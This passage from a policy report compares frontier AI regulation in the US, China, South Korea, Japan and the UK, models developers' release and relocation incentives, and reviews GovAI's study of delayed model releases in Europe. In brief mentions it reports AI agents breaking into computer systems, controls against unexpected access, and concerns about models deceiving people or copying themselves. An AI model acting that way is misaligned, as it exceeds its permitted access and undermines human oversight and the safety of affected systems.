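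On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign the accord.

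The accord had no official deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. It also announces a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
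- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls. It also "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The audit commitment could take effect a year before Illinois's audit requirement, but a company that misses a deadline under the accord breaks no law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". The accord also doesn't require a company's auditor to meet Illinois's independence rules.

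The FTC might be able to enforce such promises to some extent, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry shows that existing federal law still applies to these developers, but it does not itself impose new safety duties on them.

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael. Clayton said the group would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, the group is also to review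 how the government learns about breaches and hacks, and to make recommendations that rely on existing legal powers.

The Super Intelligence Force had begun work by 16 October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 12 November its members discussed national standards for those reports and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical industries to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). AI companies had often disclosed break-ins by their own agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

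The force has so far held meetings and agreed on dates, but it has not produced a binding federal duty to report incidents. Its report is due around February 2027, after the New York and Illinois acts take effect.

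## How China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom regulate frontier AI

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public inside the country. A Chinese developer can train a very large model without reporting how much compute it used, but it must complete a security assessment and a filing before it opens a chatbot to Chinese users. South Korea uses the same compute threshold as the American states. Japan and the United Kingdom rely on companies to cooperate.

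### What China requires before a launch

The main Chinese regulation is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including services that other companies access through an API. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a description that normally covers general chatbots.

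The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, treats these steps as a condition of launch, although the text of Article 17 does not state that the provider must finish them beforehand. The developer assesses its own service, and the CAC then reviews the results.

A technical document from February 2024 explains what to test. It later became the basis for a national standard, according to a note to the draft translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The developer must sample each source of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Finally, it needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no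 more than 5% of the second, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

Many of these tests concern politics. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They also ban discriminatory, violent and false content. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that a model would refuse to give a skilled hacker dangerous help, and a weak model could fail for discussing historical events the government censors.

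The measures set no maximum fine. Article 21 leaves penalties to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and finally suspend the service. For a company with many Chinese users, suspension is probably a bigger threat than a fine.

### Labels and AI companions

Since September 2025, providers have also had to give AI-generated content two labels, one that users can see or hear and one in the file's metadata that software can read. Online platforms must check uploads for these labels. A compulsory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical details. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expects it to apply to AI companions too.

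China has had separate rules for AI companions since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research. A model that is exempt as a coding assistant can therefore be covered when it is used as a companion.

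A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial office of the CAC before launching such a service, after a major technical change, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A company gains little by staying under the user thresholds, because it already needs an assessment to launch. App stores must check that the provider has completed the assessment.

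Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and notify a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life seems to be at risk. The highest fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), is for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service.

The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) thought the draft of these rules could cover services offered into China from abroad. Latham & Watkins, working from the final text, consider this unlikely because the rules do not mention foreign providers. By contrast, Article 20 of the 2023 measures lets the CAC have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks those measures.

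### Research inside China and services sold abroad

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers internal research and services sold only abroad. A Chinese company that sells only in Europe therefore avoids the security assessment, but it must still follow the EU's rules, under which the AI Office has already questioned several Chinese firms.

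Other Chinese rules narrow both exemptions. Ethics review measures that took effect in March 2026 apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies doing AI research and development in China, according to Han Kun (2026). Ethics committees review projects and report to a national registry every year. Outside experts must also review three kinds of work:

- Systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's emotions or health.
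- Models that can steer public opinion.
- Highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings.

Some frontier research could fall into the last two groups. But expert review depends on the kind of system or its use, so a large training run alone does not trigger it. A company that has already completed a filing with an ethics review under the algorithm or generative AI rules can skip the expert step.

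On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would require a licence to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights, source code and architecture. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), no licence would be needed for foreigners to use a model through an app or a programming interface, but one would be needed to put the model on infrastructure abroad.

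The licence rules were still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer published *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) on 3 December. But a temporary duty to register took effect immediately. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) not to confuse the two. Exporters must register with the commerce ministry before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, even if the deal began before October.

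Suppose the invented developer Halden AI opens a laboratory in Shanghai and trains a model there with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The 2023 measures require nothing of Halden while the model stays in the laboratory, although an ethics committee may have to review the project. If Halden sells access in Europe from servers in Shanghai, it needs no Chinese security assessment, and under the draft it would need no export licence. If the draft becomes law, Halden would need a licence to copy the weights to its data centre near Stockholm. It may already have to register such a transfer within its own group, but Akin notes that the scope of the registration duty is unsettled. Halden has to complete the security assessment and filing only when it opens the model to the Chinese public.

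### How far China regulates frontier risk

The export proposal contains China's closest equivalent to the EU and US state thresholds. It covers any model that meets one of three tests: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking on some measure of capability or use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes these tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a legal class of sensitive information. Both law firms treat training on such data as a separate ground for control, which seems the better reading.

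No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, according to estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The highest estimate was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. The parameter test matters more for now, and four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, already met it.

Chinese developers often build mixture-of-experts models, which need relatively little training compute for their size. Take a model with two trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and 30 trillion training tokens. By the formula given earlier, training it takes

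6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of 10^26, yet the model would need a Chinese export licence. The parameter test is weak because developers choose how many parameters their models have. ChinaTalk suggests that laboratories could release models with just under two trillion parameters, or release larger ones quickly before the rules become final, because technology already in the public domain through open release is exempt.

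A spokesperson for the commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk instead groups the frontier-model controls with those that mainly protect intellectual property. The draft fits ChinaTalk's description better, because a licence determines who outside China may receive the technology but does not require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities or make it safer for people in China.

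Chinese documents on domestic services mention frontier risks. The February 2024 technical document asks providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for these risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities started building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026. The concerns behind the benchmark include data leaks and hallucinations, which are ordinary product faults.

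China may introduce broader duties. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning commission, said the commission was speeding up legislation on AI from development through to use. SBS News' *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* reports that the rules would extend from data to computing resources, and that he wanted developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* adds that companies would get a transition period. If the law matches his description, internal development would lose much of its current exemption. However, his remarks at the briefing are not binding, and he gave no compute threshold.

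### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply only to AI systems that use the most advanced technology, pose a wide and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights, and were trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by government decree. When the act took effect, officials said no model yet met all these conditions, so the safety duties may have had little practical effect so far.

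A developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer does not need the ministry's approval to release the system. Regardless of training compute, companies must also tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and label what it produces.

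The ministry can impose fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to inform users, failing to appoint a required representative, or disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects the safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it then disobeys such an order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so they cannot begin before late January 2027.

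The act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of three thresholds: a trillion won in annual revenue, ten billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative files the safety results, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. Hiring a representative is cheap, but it is likely to be the first expense the act imposes on the largest American developers.

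### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law created an AI headquarters in the cabinet under the prime minister and requires it to draw up a national plan. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give the companies guidance or advice.

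The law contains no compute threshold, no approval before release and no fines. A company that ignored official advice would risk bad publicity and a poor relationship with the ministries it deals with. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still carry penalties. Relying on cooperation works best with companies that have a large Japanese business to protect, and gives the government little influence over a foreign developer whose open-weight model people in Japan download.

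Britain has more technical capacity than Japan's law requires, but no more legal power over frontier developers than Japan has. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before release with the developers' agreement, but cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. In October 2026, the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

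In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to pause risky training and block deployment. The duties would apply during development, going further than the EU AI Act, which excludes research before a model reaches the market.

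The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs at the end of November that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response: a cabinet committee on AI, an offer of independent evaluation by AISI, and a proposed international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He asked companies to be transparent but did not require it. By early December the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill.

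### The regimes side by side

The table covers rules for developers of general or frontier models, plus China's rules on AI companions. It leaves out the Chinese export proposal, which was not yet law.

| Regime | What triggers a duty | Required before release | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Foreign companies covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Placing a general-purpose model on the market; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Documentation; for systemic-risk models, also notice, testing and risk reduction | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if they place a model on the EU market |
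| US federal government | No frontier statute | Nothing; testing is voluntary | No agency | None specific to frontier models | No specific duty |
| California, and New York and Illinois from 2027 | Training above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and information on the model | State authorities | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for later violations in the other two | Yes, with a sufficient link to the state |
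| China, generative services | Offering a service to the mainland public | Security assessment and filing, if the service could influence opinion or mobilise people | CAC and other agencies | No maximum in the measures; other laws set fines, and regulators can suspend the service | Yes; the CAC can have them blocked |
| China, companion services | Offering continuing emotional interaction to the mainland public | Safety assessment | CAC and other agencies | 200,000 yuan and an order to stop the service | Probably not if based abroad |
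| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP plus two further conditions for safety duties; generative AI for transparency duties | No approval; notice to users and continuing risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, with no fines before late January 2027 | Yes; large ones need a representative |
| Japan | Developing or using AI in business | Nothing | Government guidance and advice only | None | No exemption, but no penalty either |
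| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | Nothing; AISI tests by agreement | No frontier regulator | None specific to frontier models | Only through voluntary testing |

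## When a developer gains by shifting activity

A developer that faces all these regimes has to decide, product by product, which markets are worth entering. For the EU, the decision comes down to a simple comparison. Let R be what a product would earn in the EU after the ordinary costs of serving customers there. Let C be the extra cost of complying with EU law, p the chance of a fine and F the size of the fine. A developer that cares only about profit releases the product if

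R > C + p × F

The developer's head office location does not appear in this sum, because the AI Act's duties depend on where a product is sold. If Halden AI, the invented developer from the earlier sections, moves its headquarters from Lyon to Delaware, R, p and F stay the same. C rises slightly, because a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

The calculation is different for a rule tied to an activity, such as copying text to train a model. Halden can train elsewhere and keep its European customers, so R drops out of the calculation. It gains by moving the training if the saving exceeds the extra cost of working elsewhere. If training in the EU required €40 million of copyright licences that training in Texas did not, and the Texas run otherwise cost €10 million more, Halden would save €30 million by training there.

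### A flagship model and a minor feature

Suppose Halden has grown to a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year, so the most the Commission could fine it under the AI Act is €600 million. It is ready to release a flagship model and a feature that lets the model remember what is in a user's photos. Every figure in the table is an assumption, and the earnings cover the two years before Halden replaces each product.

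| | Flagship model | Photo feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU earnings, R | €4 billion | €10 million |
| Cost of complying, C | €50 million | €4 million |
| Chance of a fine, p | 5% | 2% |
| Size of the fine, F | €600 million | €600 million |
| Expected fine, p × F | €30 million | €12 million |
| Gain from releasing | €3.92 billion | −€6 million |

Halden could pay the maximum fine six times and still make money on the flagship. The feature loses money if the chance of a fine is 2%, and only breaks even at 1%.

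Most of the difference arises because the Act sets the maximum fine as a share of the whole company's turnover. A feature that earns €10 million exposes Halden to the same maximum fine, €600 million, as a model that earns €4 billion. The feature earns little because only the sales it adds count, and most of its users would pay for the model without it. Developers therefore have much more reason to hold back minor features than flagship models.

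This result assumes that Halden bases its calculation on the maximum fine, but a real fine over a minor feature would probably be far smaller. If F were €60 million, the expected fine would drop to €1.2 million and Halden would release the feature. The example also applies the AI Act's maximum to both products, although a photo feature is more likely to raise problems under data protection law.

### Waiting for a clearer answer

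Halden can also release a product late. Suppose it spends six months talking to regulators about the photo feature, and this cuts the chance of a fine from 2% to 0.25%. It loses a quarter of the feature's earnings, or €2.5 million, but the expected fine falls from €12 million to €1.5 million. Halden ends up with

€7.5 million − €4 million − €1.5 million = €2 million

which beats both releasing the feature at once and never releasing it. The same delay to the flagship would cost €1 billion in earnings and save at most the €30 million expected fine. Both losses would be smaller if some customers simply waited, and larger if they went to a competitor and stayed there.

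Legal uncertainty gives a company more reason to delay a launch. It raises C, because the company pays for more legal advice, and p, because the company can't be sure it has done enough to comply. Launching and then withdrawing a product is also risky, since the company may still be liable for the months it was on sale. But outsiders can't easily measure uncertainty, so companies can exaggerate it. Meta's objection to the Code of Practice on these grounds could reflect a real fear of fines, an attempt to change the rules, or both.

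### What compliance costs

Public estimates of C for general-purpose models are scarce. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the heaviest set of duties then under negotiation. It used public data and interviews with experts at AI companies and testing organisations. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, that each would fail its first outside evaluation and need a second, and that larger models take longer to test.

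The table gives its figures, with rounded totals.

| Training compute | Internal testing | Outside testing | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.36 million | €0.10 million | €0.36 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €0.48 million | €0.14 million | €0.36 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
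| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | €0.51 million | €0.16 million | €0.36 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €0.64 million | €0.41 million | €0.36 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are small partly because The Future Society compared the cost of compliance with the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. The totals in euros don't have this problem, but they are probably too low for the final law. They leave out incident reports, regular updates to the AI Office and protecting a model's weights from theft, which alone could cost more than everything in the table. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter duties than those under discussion, which is a reason to treat its numbers with some caution, although it chose several assumptions that raise the estimated cost.

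The Code of Practice gives no figure for compliance costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it states only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The same article cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but this is for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to different requirements, so it is a poor guide to what a model provider pays.

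The €50 million cost assumed for Halden's flagship is about 35 times the highest total in the table, and the flagship still earns almost €4 billion. The true cost would have to be many times higher than that to keep such a model out of Europe.

The estimates also suggest that developers gain little by staying under 10^25 FLOP. Documentation duties apply on both sides of that threshold, so crossing it mainly adds the cost of testing, which is about €620,000 on these figures. The Future Society put the investment in a model of that size at €234 million. Few developers would accept a weaker model to save €620,000, or even ten times as much. Fear of fines or of close examination by the Commission would be a better reason to stay under the threshold.

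### One version or two

Once Halden sells in the EU, it has to decide what to sell everywhere else. Selling the EU version in other markets has two costs: V, the running cost of complying there, and L, the sales it loses if the stricter version is more expensive or less useful. Making a second, looser version costs D, the expense of developing, testing and maintaining two products. Halden sells the EU version everywhere if

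V + L < D

The fixed cost of complying drops out of the inequality because Halden has already paid it to enter the EU. This inequality is a simplified form of the one Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) use in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* to predict when companies will follow EU rules where no law requires them to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this behavior the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book.

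Bradford gives five conditions for it. The table shows how each affects Halden's decision, and how Siegmann and Anderljung judged it for AI.

| Bradford's condition | How it works | Judgment for AI in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large market | Companies lose too much by leaving | Met; the EU was at least 15% of the global AI market |
| Regulatory capacity | Well-written rules cost less to follow, and enforcement makes ignoring them risky | Met |
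| Strict rules | Without stricter rules, the EU has nothing to spread | Likely, at least compared with the United States |
| Inelastic demand and supply | Customers and sellers stay when a product gets more expensive or less useful | Fairly likely for some products |
| Indivisibility | Making two versions is expensive | True of some products but not others |

The last condition matters most for Halden, because D depends on how early in development the two versions have to differ. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". If a rule changes what Halden may train on, a second version needs a second training run, which could cost hundreds of millions of euros. If the rule only requires a warning at the start of a chat, Halden can show the warning only in Europe for almost nothing.

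The EU's limited share of users also weakens the Brussels effect for safeguards whose cost rises with the number of users. If the EU has 15% of an AI product's users and the rest of the world has 85%, a safeguard that costs the same for every user, such as having a person review certain answers, would cost nearly six times as much in the rest of the world as in the EU. Companies would therefore tend to limit such safeguards to EU users and apply those with a single upfront cost to everybody.

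Siegmann and Anderljung analysed the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They expected companies to apply the rules worldwide for medical devices and perhaps for software that manages workers, but thought this unlikely for products that mostly serve governments or regional markets. For general-purpose models, they thought the outcome depended partly on whether developers would have to split off a separate EU version early in development.

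Article 55 of the final Act fits their conditions for worldwide use fairly well. Halden gains little by guarding its model's weights in Stockholm if a thief can copy them in Texas. Its test results also apply wherever the model is sold. But Halden doesn't need to send its incident reports to governments that don't ask for them, so even a strong Brussels effect would spread the Act's safeguards more than its supervision.

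The theory assumes that a product which satisfies EU law is legal everywhere else. That is not true in China, where content tests require answers that Halden would not want to give in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought an effect on China less likely, but because the largest Chinese technology companies mostly do not operate outside China, and those that do tend to have separate products already. Their best precedent for an effect abroad is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018. They cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave US users both the GDPR's right to have their data erased and its right to take it elsewhere.

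Siegmann and Anderljung also consider whether other governments will copy EU law, which they call a de jure Brussels effect. Governments might adopt the rules because they admire them, encounter them in international negotiations, or want to ease trade. Companies that already comply might also lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the cost too. Siegmann and Anderljung found this last route documented for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme.

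### Two governments and one industry

The opposite prediction is a race to the bottom, in which governments compete for companies by loosening their rules until all have weaker rules than they want.

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, each choose strict or lenient AI rules. When their rules match, each has AI investment worth 5. When only one is lenient, investment worth 4 moves to it from the other. Lenient rules cause accidents and misuse at home, which reduce that country's result by 3. Norland's result comes first in each cell.

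| | Sudland is strict | Sudland is lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norland is strict | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| Norland is lenient | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Norland does better with lenient rules whatever Sudland chooses. It gets 6 instead of 5 if Sudland is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if Sudland is lenient. The same is true for Sudland, so both choose lenient rules and get 2, when they could have had 5 by both being strict. In general, a country gains from lenient rules if the investment that would move is worth more than the harm at home.

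The argument holds only if enough companies move because of the rules and the two governments cannot make a binding agreement. Strict rules must also attract no business, for instance from customers who trust products made under them.

The first assumption is weak for the AI Act. If Norland's rules apply to everything sold in Norland, a developer that moves to Sudland must still follow them to sell in Norland, so little investment should move. The assumption is stronger for rules that apply where companies train their models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power check their customers' identities and keep records of very large training runs. It warns that this will work only if many countries adopt it, because AI activity could otherwise move to places with less oversight. This is a forecast about a proposed rule,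 but it follows from the game because a customer can rent chips in another country.

The usual reply to the race-to-the-bottom argument is that safety failures hurt the lenient country too. In the example, if lenient rules do 5 units of harm at home instead of 3, Norland gets 4 by being lenient while Sudland is strict, less than the 5 it gets by staying strict. Both countries then keep strict rules without a treaty.

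This works for harm that stays at home, such as a chatbot that gives local users dangerous medical advice, but not for harm that crosses borders, as the harm from cyberattacks and engineered pandemics mostly does. Suppose that, in the first table, each country's lenient rules also reduced the other country's payoff by 2. Each would then get 0 when both are lenient, but neither would change its choice, because Norland cannot reduce the damage from Sudland by tightening its own rules. A government may also give less weight to a rare disaster in ten years' time than to a data centre it could lose this year.

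### What happened to banks, factories and apps

Economists have tested versions of these arguments on industries with much longer records than AI. Banking gives the clearest evidence that money moves towards lighter rules. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked bank lending and investment from 26 countries into 120 others between 1996 and 2007, and compared it with surveys of each country's banking rules. The average flow grew by 2.9% a year. With other measured conditions held constant, growth was 2.25 percentage points higher for the country with the fewest restrictions on bank activities than for the country with the most.

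Houston and colleagues also found that, among 301 large banks, those from strictly regulated countries were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lightly regulated ones. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) found a similar pattern in takeovers. It covered deals announced between 1995 and 2012, including 916 in which a bank took majority control of a foreign bank, and buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets' countries.

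These studies cannot rule out that governments changed their rules in response to the flow of money. Houston and colleagues tried to address this with factors such as a country's latitude, which is related to its banking rules but should not affect bank flows directly. Their results held up, though they accept that reverse causation remains possible.

They also found that lighter rules had a much stronger effect in countries that protected property and creditors well. The same should hold for AI, because a developer is unlikely to put a valuable model in a country where it can't rely on the courts or the electricity supply. The size of the effect applies less well to AI, because lending can move much more easily than a training run that needs thousands of chips in one place. A bank's foreign subsidiary is also regulated mainly by the country it operates in, so the banking evidence is relevant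 to where Halden might train or test, but much less so to whether it would stop selling in Europe.

Research on pollution points to smaller effects. *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness* (Karlsson, 2025) describes the pollution haven hypothesis, which predicts that polluting production will move to countries with weaker environmental rules. *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness* (Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor) distinguishes this from the milder "pollution haven effect", in which stricter rules raise costs and make a country's producers less competitive. This effect can occur without factories moving in large numbers.

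That is roughly what researchers have found. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, a review of the evidence, concludes that environmental rules can reduce trade and employment and change where companies put their plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that these effects are small compared with general trends in production. *Do environmental policies affect global value chains* (2016) compared manufacturing exports across OECD members and large emerging economies from the 1990s to the 2000s. Stricter rules had no significant effect on a country's total trade in manufactured goods, though they put its dirty industries at a disadvantage and helped its cleaner ones.

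A rule on how a factory operates resembles a rule on where Halden trains, so these studies give us reason not to assume that every cost difference will make developers leave. If the estimates above are roughly right, compliance is also a small share of a large model's cost, which should make leaving even less likely. But a steelmaker that moves abroad has to ship its steel back, while Halden can serve Paris from Texas at little extra cost, which makes moving easier for Halden.

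The GDPR is the closest precedent for the AI Act because it too covers companies outside Europe that serve people in the EU. Its maximum fine is 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

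The apps that left were mostly little used, and together accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One developer had withdrawn several small apps to reduce the risk, and blamed an unclear legal situation. This closely resembles Halden's decision about the photo feature.

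It is less certain how much of the fall the law caused. The GDPR affected apps almost everywhere, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store around that time, and the number of apps in Apple's store did not drop in the same way. Janßen and colleagues looked at Google's policies and thought their timing didn't match the fall. The fall in new apps is better evidence of a GDPR effect because it happened in both stores. However, it began before the law took effect, so developers may have been preparing for the law, or something else may have started the decline.

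The result does not carry over to flagship models, which earn far more than a typical app. It is more relevant to small AI companies and minor features. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, so developers evidently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. Halden's €10 million for the photo feature is a similar guess. The result suggests that some of the features developers keep out of Europe because they look minor would have become popular, a loss that Halden's calculation leaves out.

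## Models delayed or withheld in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in June 2026, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. John Lidiard and his co-authors found that 11% of these releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

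### What GovAI counted

The 11% includes both models that arrived late and models that never arrived, so it doesn't show the average wait. The most prominent delay, of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, was only partial. People in the EU waited 71 days for the model's web app, but European developers could build products on it through its programming interface (API) as soon as American developers could. Claude 3 Opus was for a time the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. GovAI reports no other delay of a top-ranked model in the EU, and none in the UK. This fits the release calculation in the previous section, in which a developer loses far too much by holding back a flagship model.

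GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three cases fall into neither group.

The 68 cases are probably the sum of separate counts for the EU and the UK. Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 for the EU, and 7% is about 26 for the UK. These add up to 67, and rounding could explain the difference. A model that Meta held back from both markets would then count twice. If this is right, at least a dozen releases reached the UK on time but reached the EU late or never.

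Regulation was thus the main cause in 82% of the cases. Markeviciute wrote in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that EU data protection rules were delaying or blocking 11% of releases, but that figure includes delays from all causes. If the 82% share held for the EU alone, regulation of all kinds would account for the delay or blocking of about 9% of releases.

The study's weakest step is working out the causes of delays from public sources. Developers often don't explain why a launch is late, and when they do, they may choose the explanation that suits them. Blaming strict European rules sounds better to investors than admitting to a chip shortage, and it helps with lobbying. Outsiders who rely on such statements will overcount regulatory delays, but they will miss cases where a company's lawyers ask for more time and the company doesn't disclose it. GovAI collected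 extensive feedback on the report, but the report did not go through formal peer review.

GovAI found that data protection law was the main legal obstacle, especially for models trained on personal data. The GDPR requires a lawful ground for using such data, and regulators were slow to clarify how this applies to training a language model. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. Britain adopted the GDPR before it left the EU and still has broadly similar law, so differences in the wording of the law can't explain much of the gap between 11% and 7%. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance in the EU.

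Delays have become less common over time, and GovAI offers two possible reasons. The four companies have turned from research groups into commercial businesses with proper compliance departments, and regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to chatbots. If the companies got better at compliance, a new law such as the AI Act should cause only short delays, but if they were waiting for clear answers, a new law with many open questions could bring the delays back.

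GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. The regulatory news service MLex reported this under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026). But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, which ends before enforcement began. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. This is decent evidence that the duties by themselves did not keep models out, but it doesn't show how the same companies behave now that they risk a fine.

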